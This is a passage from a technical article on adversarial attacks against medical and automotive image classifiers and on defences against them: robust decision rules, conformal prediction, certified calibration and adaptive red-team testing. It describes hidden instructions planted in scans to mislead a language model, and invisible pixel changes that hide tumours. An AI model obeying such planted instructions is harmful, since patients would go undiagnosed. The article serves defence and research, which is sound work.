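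*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A real product would probably be wrong less often, but an attacker could arrange the same sequence, with a long run of correct suggestions before the wrong ones.

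Experience protected readers better from false AI findings in a smaller study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers called 63% of scans unremarkable without false AI findings but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases.

Wrong advice can change the treatment even when the doctor gets the diagnosis right. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists saw false risk estimates for breast findings. They changed their recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly. Recording only their diagnoses would have meant counting all of these cases as successes.

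An obvious remedy is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, then steadily lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 0% in the last ten.

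The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them judged each sound alone before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but they abandoned many correct ones. In the last block, their final answers were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse. Many of the participants were beginners, and they couldn't examine the patient or order another test. Still, the AI was wrong every time in the last block, and a careful attacker would be much harder to notice.

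### A second reading that the AI cannot influence

The participants in that experiment first answered correctly, then changed their answers. A clinic can prevent this by acting on the first reading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) distinguishes three ways to use AI in screening: as an independent reader that replaces one of two radiologists, as a triage tool that sorts examinations by risk, and as an assistant whose advice the radiologist sees before deciding. Of the three, the assistant interacts most with the radiologist's judgement.

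The table compares these arrangements under attack by their loss per 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have cancer. It uses GPT-4o's miss rates and the imperfect second reader from the section on deferral, who adds 0.3 to the loss per patient, misses one cancer in ten and sends one healthy patient in 20 to biopsy. The clinic does a biopsy if either the model or the radiologist reports a lesion. The comparison assumes that an independent radiologist's errors are unrelated to the model's, and that a radiologist who has seen the model's answer misses half of the cancers the model missed. The figure of one half is a guess, but it implies a weaker influence than the mammogram experiment found. The losses again leave out the model's own false alarms.

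| Arrangement | No attack | Hidden instruction in every cancer patient's scan |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 440 | 1,780 |
| Radiologist alone | 548 | 548 |
| Model and independent radiologist | 392 | 526 |
| Model and radiologist who sees its answer first | 568 | 1,238 |

Having a doctor read independently of the model is far more valuable here than merely having a doctor present. But because either reader can trigger a biopsy, an attacker who wants false alarms only has to deceive the model, and could send all 960 healthy patients for needless biopsies.

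Real screening programmes fall between the rows. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram but saw the program's marks on it. The Dutch system described earlier used the model's decision alone when its uncertainty was low, so an attacker who could lower that uncertainty enough would bypass the radiologists.

Adding or rearranging readers helps little if the attacker has removed the tumour from the image, since every reader sees the same healthy-looking lung. The clinic would need a new scan, an older scan for comparison or a different kind of test.

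### Signatures and device rules

Software could detect tampering more reliably than doctors do. A scanner can digitally sign each image, and any later change to the file invalidates the signature. Mirsky and colleagues noted that the standard format for medical images already allowed this, but they had never seen a hospital use it. RSNA's 2026 release still lists signatures among its recommendations. Signatures would stop an attack on the network or the archive, but not a dishonest doctor who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera's lens, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, because the camera would sign the false image as genuine.

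Device rules mostly regulate how manufacturers manage such risks. In the United States, Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of connected devices to handle security flaws, provide updates and list their software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has wider cybersecurity guidance, updated in 2026, but it is not binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists evasion and data poisoning as threats, but it was still a draft in October 2026, according to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber. FDA reviewers still ask manufacturers many more questions about AI security than before, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. In the EU, the AI Act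 requires providers and hospitals to have qualified people oversee high-risk systems and override them when necessary, while the older medical-device regulation has no specific oversight duty, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026). The experiments on deference suggest that a hospital could comply with such a duty and still miss an attack.

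### How likely are real attacks?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone altering a real patient's scan to make a diagnostic AI give a wrong result. Criminals have broken into many hospitals' computer systems, but they usually lock or steal records, which makes them money and requires no knowledge of radiology.

Sceptics can also point to easier frauds. RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes* (2026) describes people using chatbots to write records of procedures that never happened. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026), participants who knew that some doctors' notes might be false caught only 36% of those that AI had altered. A fraudster who can get a false note accepted has no reason to calculate pixel changes. Even this simpler fraud may be uncommon. The Pittsburgh hospital group and insurer UPMC told reporters that it had not seen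 a significant number of AI-generated attempts, and neither had Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme.

Attacks on diagnostic AI are a concern partly because hospitals that don't verify signatures and doctors who rarely notice false images would report few attacks even if attacks were taking place. The lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it seems, though it isn't evidence that they are happening.

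The incentives for attacks are also growing. Finlayson and colleagues predicted in 2018 that algorithms would help decide which treatments insurers pay for. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. An 83-year-old man in Seattle was refused payment for a spinal injection three times before he learned that the decision had come from an AI. His doctors had responded to the first refusal by sending more documents. A dishonest clinic would probably send false ones, so text seems a likelier target than scans for now. Hidden instructions make attacks on both easier because they take no technical skill. Insurers are preparing for false images too. Highmark, for example, is adding a tool that checks individual pixels for anomalies.

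A clinic can evaluate some precautions without knowing how common attacks are. Suppose it estimates a one-in-1,000 chance that malware alters its scans in a given year. If it relied on GPT-4o alone, the threat would add an average of 1.3 to the yearly loss per 1,000 patients, slightly more than the loss from one needless biopsy. Adding an independent radiologist lowers the loss by 48 even without an attack, because the radiologist also catches the model's ordinary misses.

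## Decision rules that allow for an attacker

All the decision rules compared so far start from the classifier's score, which an attacker may have changed. A clinic or carmaker can instead use a rule that allows for the attacker. It can estimate how often attackers alter inputs and correct the probability accordingly. It can assume a limit on how much an attacker could change and choose the action that does best under the worst change within that limit. Or it can use a classifier whose uncertainty provably stays within bounds when the input changes slightly.

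Correcting the probability requires a forecast of what attackers will do. Worst-case rules and certificates do not, but they protect only against changes within the stated limit.

### When a second reading becomes worthwhile

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have cancer, and its classifier gives each scan either a low or a high score. Without an attack, 90% of the benign cases and 1% of the malignant ones score low, which makes 810 patients without cancer and one with it. A patient with a low score therefore has a 1 in 811 chance of cancer, or about 0.12%, so the clinic should discharge these patients.

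Now suppose an attacker alters the scans of a share f of the patients with cancer, and every altered scan scores low. The number of cancers with low scores rises to 1 + 99f, so

probability of cancer given a low score = (1 + 99f) / (811 + 99f).

The losses are the same as before: 50 for a missed cancer, 1 for a needless biopsy and 0.3 for a second reading that always settles the diagnosis. The table gives the total loss for the patients with low scores.

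| Share of cancers altered | Risk behind a low score | Discharge | Second reading | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | 50 | 243 | 810 |
| 1% | 0.25% | 100 | 244 | 810 |
| 4% | 0.61% | 248 | 244 | 810 |
| 10% | 1.3% | 545 | 246 | 810 |
| 15% | 1.9% | 793 | 248 | 810 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 1,040 | 249 | 810 |

Second readings become worthwhile when attackers alter the images of about 4% of cancers. If biopsy is the only alternative to discharge, it becomes worthwhile at about 15%. Checks that add less loss of their own are justified at lower attack rates.

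The clinic can't work out f by watching its scores. When f rises from 0% to 15%, the share of patients with low scores rises only from 81.1% to 82.6%, which could easily happen for other reasons.

However, the clinic doesn't need to know f exactly. Each loss in the table either stays constant or rises linearly with f, so only the average of f matters. If the clinic estimates a 90% chance of no attack and a 10% chance of an attack on half its cancer patients' scans, the average is 5%, and it should order second readings. If it estimates a one-in-1,000 chance that malware alters every cancer patient's scan, the average is 0.1%, and it should discharge patients instead.

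These figures assume a perfect second reader. With the reader described earlier, who misses one cancer in ten and sends one healthy patient in 20 to biopsy, the break-even share is about 5%. A second reading of the same image is never worthwhile if the attacker has erased the tumour from it.

### Forecasting the attacker

Past cases rarely show how often attackers alter scans, so a clinic has to estimate f by considering who might attack and why. Adversarial risk analysis is a method for doing this, and Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) apply it to classifiers in *Adversarial classification*. Earlier work had treated the problem as a game in which each side knows the other's gains, costs and beliefs, an assumption they consider unrealistic in security. Their method analyzes the problem from the defender's point of view and treats the attacker's choice as uncertain.

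1. From unaltered data, the defender estimates how common each class is and what its inputs look like.
2. The defender describes the attacker's problem: the gain if a malignant case passes as benign, the loss if the attack fails, the cost of the attack, and the attacker's own estimate of the chance of failure.
3. The defender gives each of these a range of plausible values, draws from the ranges many times, and finds the attacker's best choice in each draw.
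4. The share of draws in which the attacker would turn an original input x into the observed input x′ becomes the forecast probability of that change.
5. The defender adds up all the originals that could have led to x′ and chooses the action with the best expected utility.

For malignant cases, the last step uses

p(x′ | malignant) = Σ P(attacker turns x into x′) × p(x | malignant),

where the sum runs over the possible originals x, including x′ itself left unchanged. Naveiro and colleagues assume that the attacker leaves innocent cases alone, so the term for benign cases stays as it was. The example with low and high scores is this formula with only two possible inputs.

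Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the clinic discharges the patient, loses 20 if a reader finds the cancer, and loses 1 either way for altering the scan. If the reader finds the cancer with probability q, the attacker's expected gain is 10 × (1 − q) − 20 × q − 1, which is positive when q is below 30%. The clinic doesn't know these numbers, so it draws many plausible sets of them. If the attack is worthwhile in 40 of 1,000 draws, the forecast for f is 4%.

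The attacker's estimate of q depends on what the clinic does, which depends on what the clinic expects of the attacker. Naveiro and colleagues follow this chain of beliefs only as far as the defender has information, then use a deliberately vague distribution. Because attackers may respond to the clinic's policy, f isn't fixed. Second readings may deter attackers and lower f below 4%, but f could rise again if the clinic then stopped the readings. The clinic should therefore forecast f separately for each policy it is considering.

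The assumption that attackers leave benign cases alone fits an attacker who wants cancers missed, but not a dishonest doctor who makes healthy tissue look diseased to justify surgery. To account for that fraud, the clinic would also have to estimate the share of benign cases that are altered, and a high score would then indicate a lower risk of cancer.

### Averaging over possible originals

A real scan could have come from too many originals to list. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) instead gives each original a probability distribution, called a channel, over altered inputs. The paper derives two kinds of defence from this channel.

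A reactive defence works backwards from the observed input. It replaces the classifier's probability for x′ with an average over the originals that might have produced x′. In its simplest form, the candidates are the training examples x₁, x₂ and so on:

p(y | x′) ≈ Σ wᵢ × p(y | xᵢ), with wᵢ = P(x′ | xᵢ) / Σ P(x′ | xₖ).

Suppose only two training scans could plausibly have led to the observed one. The classifier gives the first a 0.1% probability of cancer and the second 60%, and the channel is 19 times as likely to produce the observed scan from the first as from the second. The weights are then 95% and 5%, and the corrected probability is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 3.1%. This is above the usual 2% threshold for a biopsy.

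This defence needs the whole training set during use. It also needs the probability P(x′ | xᵢ), which has no usable formula for many realistic attacks. An engineer can run such an attack on an image but can't calculate how likely it was to produce a particular result.

A proactive defence accounts for the attacker during training. For each training image, it draws random alterations from the channel and trains the network to give a high probability to the correct label on all of them. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the channel always returns the same alteration for a given image, the most damaging one that can be found, and training produces a single network instead of a distribution over networks.

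Arce and colleagues tested these defences on handwritten digits, using Bayesian networks against an attacker with full knowledge. The table includes the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the network gives the true digit a higher probability.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack on label | Accuracy, attack raising uncertainty | Negative log-likelihood, no attack | Negative log-likelihood, attack on label |
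|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 89% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Training on a random mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 94% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Reactive, updated for each input | 89% | 81% | 88% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The reactive defence resisted the attack on labels best, but its probabilities were poor. A program that gave every digit a probability of 10% would have a negative log-likelihood of 2.30, which is better than the reactive defence achieved even without an attack. Someone who needs only the most probable digit could use this defence, but a clinic that applies a 2% threshold could not rely on its probabilities. Arce and colleagues attribute its loss of accuracy on clean images to the simplifications they made to run it.

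Training on a mixture of attacks gave much better probabilities. However, the mixture included attacks of the kinds used in the test, so the defence relied on a largely correct forecast of the attacks. Another network, which learned its own distribution of attacks without information about those methods, reached 60% accuracy under the attack on labels, compared with 70% for the network trained on the mixture.

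None of these tests involved unequal losses. Arce and colleagues describe the step from robust predictions to robust decisions as crucial future work.

### Guarding against the worst permitted change

A clinic with no basis for a forecast can set a limit on the attacker's changes instead. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, consider a doctor who chooses a treatment while some of the patient's measurements, such as a cholesterol reading, may vary by up to a chosen amount ε. If U(d, x) is the utility of decision d when the measurements are x, the robust value of d is

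V(d) = the minimum of U(d, x′) over all x′ within ε of x,

and the max-min rule chooses the decision with the highest V(d). The conformal max-min rule described earlier looked for the worst label in a prediction set. This one looks for the worst input within a distance, and the utility at each input can still be an average over what might be wrong with the patient.

They prove that the best robust value can't be higher than the best ordinary utility. The observed input x is one of the permitted inputs, so the minimum utility over those inputs can't be higher than U(d, x) for any decision d. They also prove that the robust value can't rise as ε grows, because a larger ε permits every input that a smaller one does.

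The tumour example shows how quickly the drawbacks of guarding against an attacker grow. If an attacker can move a score's log-odds by up to a fixed amount in either direction, the clinic has to consider every true score within that distance of the one it sees. The last two columns describe a patient whose observed score is 0.5%.

| Permitted change in log-odds | Biopsy threshold | Action at 0.5% | Worst expected loss at 0.5% |
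|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Discharge | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.7% | Discharge | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.3% | Biopsy | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.1% | Biopsy | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.01% | Biopsy | 1.00 |

With a permitted change of 3, the threshold is the same as under CVaR over the worst 5%. If nobody has altered the scan, the biopsy at 0.5% has an expected loss of 0.995, compared with 0.25 for discharge.

Real attacks can move scores much further. In the melanoma tests described earlier, invisible changes typically took scores from above 50% to about 0.05% or less, a fall of at least 7.6 in log-odds. To guard against a fall that large, the clinic would have to biopsy anyone with a score above about one in 100,000. The max-min rule is therefore practical only when the classifier limits how far a small change in the image can move the score.

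A clinic could also apply the rule to f, the share of altered cancers. If it can't rule out an attack on every patient with cancer, the worst losses for its low-scoring patients are 5,000 for discharge, 810 for biopsy and 273 for second readings, so it should order second readings. If there is no attack, the loss from second readings is 193 higher than from discharge. If the clinic is sure that f can't exceed 3%, it should discharge them. The break-even point is 4% again, but the clinic now compares it with the highest plausible f instead of the average.

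Harikumar and colleagues mainly use the robust value to decide which patient records to collect next. In simulated data with three possible decisions, their method got better average and worst-case results than methods that ignored possible changes. An expert still has to choose which measurements can vary and by how much, and if the expert sets ε too low, the decisions appear safer than they are.

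### Prediction sets that withstand small changes

An attacker can break the coverage guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction by altering an image so that the true label's error score rises above the cut-off, which engineers set using unaltered images. Robust conformal prediction keeps the stated coverage for every alteration up to a given size.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) does this with networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. The limit is called the Lipschitz constant. If it is L for the error score, and ε is the largest permitted change to the image, no attack can move the score by more than L × ε. The method includes a label if its error score minus L × ε is no higher than the cut-off. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 0.80 meant that a set included every label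 with a probability of at least 20%. If L × ε is 0.10, that minimum falls to 10%, so a lesion with a 15% probability of malignancy gets the set {benign, malignant}, and the max-min rule leads to a biopsy.

Another approach, which works with any classifier, adds random noise to every image during both calibration and use. A small deliberate change then has less effect, because the noisy version of an altered image often could have come from the original. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, prove how much coverage an attacker can remove. If the attacker's change has size r and the noise has standard deviation σ, coverage under attack is at least

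Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To restore the original coverage, an engineer calibrates with a stricter target, Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ). For 95% coverage, the formulas give the following.

| r/σ | Coverage guaranteed under attack with a 95% target | Target needed to guarantee 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 98.4% |
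| 1 | 74% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 36% | 99.99% |

The strictest target needs about 7,500 labelled cases, because with fewer, no error score is high enough to serve as the cut-off. Adding more noise reduces r/σ, but too much can hide a small tumour. The guarantee also averages over the noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it. The clinic must therefore draw new noise for each image.

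Stricter targets lead to larger sets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Massena and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage under very small changes. Their sets contained 111 labels on average, while those of a competing method contained all 1,000. Zargarbashi and colleagues used a related method to mark the parts of street scenes that might contain pedestrians, limiting the average share of pedestrian pixels missed to 15%. On average, pedestrians filled 1.6% of the image, while the ordinary method marked 19% of it and the robust method 25%. A car that treated the whole marked area as occupied would often brake unnecessarily.

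With only two labels, a larger set means {benign, malignant} instead of {benign}, which leads to more biopsies or second readings, and an attacker may aim to cause these. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes prediction sets as large as possible. Against one adversarially trained classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the attack raised the average set size from 1.5 labels to 4.0. Coverage stayed at about 90% because the researchers had attacked the calibration images too. Since a set can hold at most ten labels, an average of 4.0 means that at least a third of the attacked images had sets with more than one label. A clinic that deferred all such cases to its radiologists would meet its coverage target but might give them more cases than they could read.

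Calibrating on attacked images is simpler than proving a bound. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) found that this method kept coverage between 88% and 92%, against a 90% target, over a range of attack strengths around the one used for calibration. Adversarial training also made the prediction sets substantially smaller. But the paper tested only one-step attacks, the type that made Bayesian uncertainty look better at detecting attacks than it was.

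Published proofs can also be wrong. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in a 2022 guarantee about how ordinary prediction sets perform under attack, and a 2024 paper had repeated it. Their corrected version uses a separate set of labelled cases. Even a correct proof covers only one way of measuring the attacker's change. Theirs applies only when the total change across all pixels is within a set limit, so it doesn't cover an attacker whose tiny changes to every pixel add up to more than that.

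Like the guarantee for ordinary prediction sets, the robust guarantee is an average over patients, so a clinic where cancer is rare could meet it and still miss every cancer.

### Certified calibration

A clinic that uses expected losses needs to know how far an attack can push its probabilities from the true rates. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a bound on this for medical image classifiers. They sort images into bins by the classifier's confidence in its predicted label. For each bin, they bound the gap between average confidence and accuracy, for any change to the images of size R or less:

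gap under attack ≤ gap on unaltered images + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) + L × R.

Here m is the number of images in the bin, δ is the permitted chance of error (5%), and L is the fastest rate at which confidence changes for any image in the bin.

The middle term accounts for the limited sample size. With 200 images in a bin, it is 9.6 percentage points. A clinic with a 2% threshold would need to reduce it to one point or less, and reaching one point takes about 18,000 images per bin.

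L is an approximation, so the bound isn't strictly proven. Fillioux and colleagues measure how steeply confidence changes at the original image and assume that it changes no faster anywhere within distance R. But a network's output can be nearly flat at one point and steep nearby, and an attacker searches for such places. The bound's middle term limits how far accuracy on a sample may differ from accuracy on the whole population, but an attack that changes labels can reduce accuracy by much more than that.

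The researchers also checked the bound directly on 11 sets of small medical images, using random noise and four standard attacks. When the test images came from the same source as the calibration images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins, compared with less than half for two simpler methods. It held less often on three sets of organ scans that differed from the calibration data. For one common network, it held in 23% to 57% of bins, depending on the attack.

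The figures are high partly because the bound is loose. On images from the same source, it differed from the measured gap by about 30 to 60 percentage points on average. If a classifier is 98% confident that some lesions are benign and the bound on the gap is 40 points, the clinic knows only that at least 58% of them are benign, which isn't enough to discharge anyone. Fillioux and colleagues call their work an exploratory first step, and it can't yet support decisions with low thresholds.

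### Whether adversarial training protects confidence

Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks that make a network mislabel its input. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues argue in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* that it also makes the network's uncertainty estimates more robust to attack, without a special defence. They base this on tests with CIFAR-10, ImageNet and an image-segmentation dataset. They measure robustness by the uncertainty span, the difference between the lowest and highest uncertainty that an attacker can produce by changing an image within a given limit.

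Their theory explains both the benefit and a drawback. For two classes, let z be the true probability of a class and β the amount by which attacks shift the prediction during training. Ordinary training leads the network towards z, while adversarial training leads it towards

z − β × (2z − 1),

which is closer to 50%. The network becomes less confident, and its confidence varies less under attack.

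In the tumour example, with a β of 0.05, a patient who certainly has no cancer would score 5%, so a clinic with a 2% threshold would biopsy everyone. Recalibrating on unaltered images can correct this, because the formula keeps patients in the same order when β is below one half. A clinic that adopts an adversarially trained classifier therefore needs to recalibrate it or reset the threshold.

Other tests are less encouraging. Galil and El-Yaniv found that standard adversarial training gave little protection against their attack on confidence. In the digit tests by Arce and colleagues, the adversarially trained network was 79% accurate under an attack that raised uncertainty, while the undefended network was 89% accurate.

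The adversarially trained network was already less accurate on unaltered digits, at 87% against 96%, and the attack reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both networks. That result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training made the network more vulnerable. An accuracy of 87% is low for such easy images, which suggests that this version of adversarial training was not strong. When Arce and colleagues added random noise to the attacks used in training, accuracy on unaltered digits returned to 96%, and accuracy under the attack on uncertainty rose to 93%. In two tests where the networks predicted a number instead of a class, adversarial training reduced errors under the same kind of attack, though other defences did much better.

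The studies also measured different things. A narrower uncertainty span limits how far an attacker can shift a model's confidence on any image, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv tested whether confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones. A clinic needs a third measure, which is how often an attack moves a patient across the clinic's own threshold.

### Testing the whole decision

A clinic or carmaker can measure that directly by attacking its complete system.

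1. **State the threat model.** The testers write down what the attacker wants, knows and can alter, with numbers where possible. For a clinic, this includes the largest change to an image, the share of patients affected, and whether the second reader sees the same altered image.
2. **Attack the action.** A test on a clinic succeeds if a patient with cancer goes home after every check, and a test on a car if it fails to stop in a closed-loop simulation or on a track. The attack should be adaptive, so the testers design it with full knowledge of the classifier, the thresholds and the rule for deferral. They also run attacks that aim for false alarms or for as many deferrals as possible.
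3. **Check the attack.** It should succeed easily against an undefended system. An attacker who may make larger changes can still make the smaller ones, so if a system seems to do better when the limit is raised, the search for attacks has failed.
4. **Report the results with and without the attack.** The report should give expected loss, coverage for each true state, and deferral load, which is the number of cases that the system passes to people.

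Reporting only one of these measures can hide the damage. The table uses the earlier example of the clinic where patients have low or high scores. Patients with high scores always have a biopsy, and the attacker alters either none or 10% of the cancer cases. A discharge counts as the set {benign}, and any other action counts as {benign, malignant}.

| Rule for low scores | Cancers altered | Loss per 1,000 patients | Coverage, all patients | Coverage, patients with cancer | Second readings |
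|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | None | 140 | 99.9% | 99% | 0 |
| Discharge | 10% | 635 | 98.9% | 89% | 0 |
| Second reading | None | 333 | 100% | 100% | 811 |
| Second reading | 10% | 336 | 100% | 100% | 821 |

When the clinic discharges patients with low scores, the attack lowers overall coverage by only one percentage point but more than quadruples the loss. Second readings keep the loss almost constant, but only if the clinic has enough radiologists to do more than 800 second readings per 1,000 patients.

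The size of the test matters as much as its design. If a system withstands all n attacks in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n for large n. This upper limit is the simplest case of the exact limit that Massena and colleagues use for coverage. The last column shows the upper limit multiplied by 50, the loss from a missed cancer.

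| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Highest failure rate still plausible | Possible loss per attacked cancer patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 32 |
| 20 | 14% | 7 |
| 100 | 3% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 |

One failure in 100 test attacks, rather than none, raises the highest plausible failure rate from 3% to 4.7%. Cars need larger tests because their losses are greater. An attack that hides a pedestrian from one car in 1,000 adds as much loss per car as one that makes every car stop needlessly. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attacks without a failure.

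The attacks counted have to be independent. Three hundred video frames from one approach to a stop sign are closer to one test than to 300. The limit also applies only to the attack the testers used, so if someone finds a stronger one, the testers have to start counting again.
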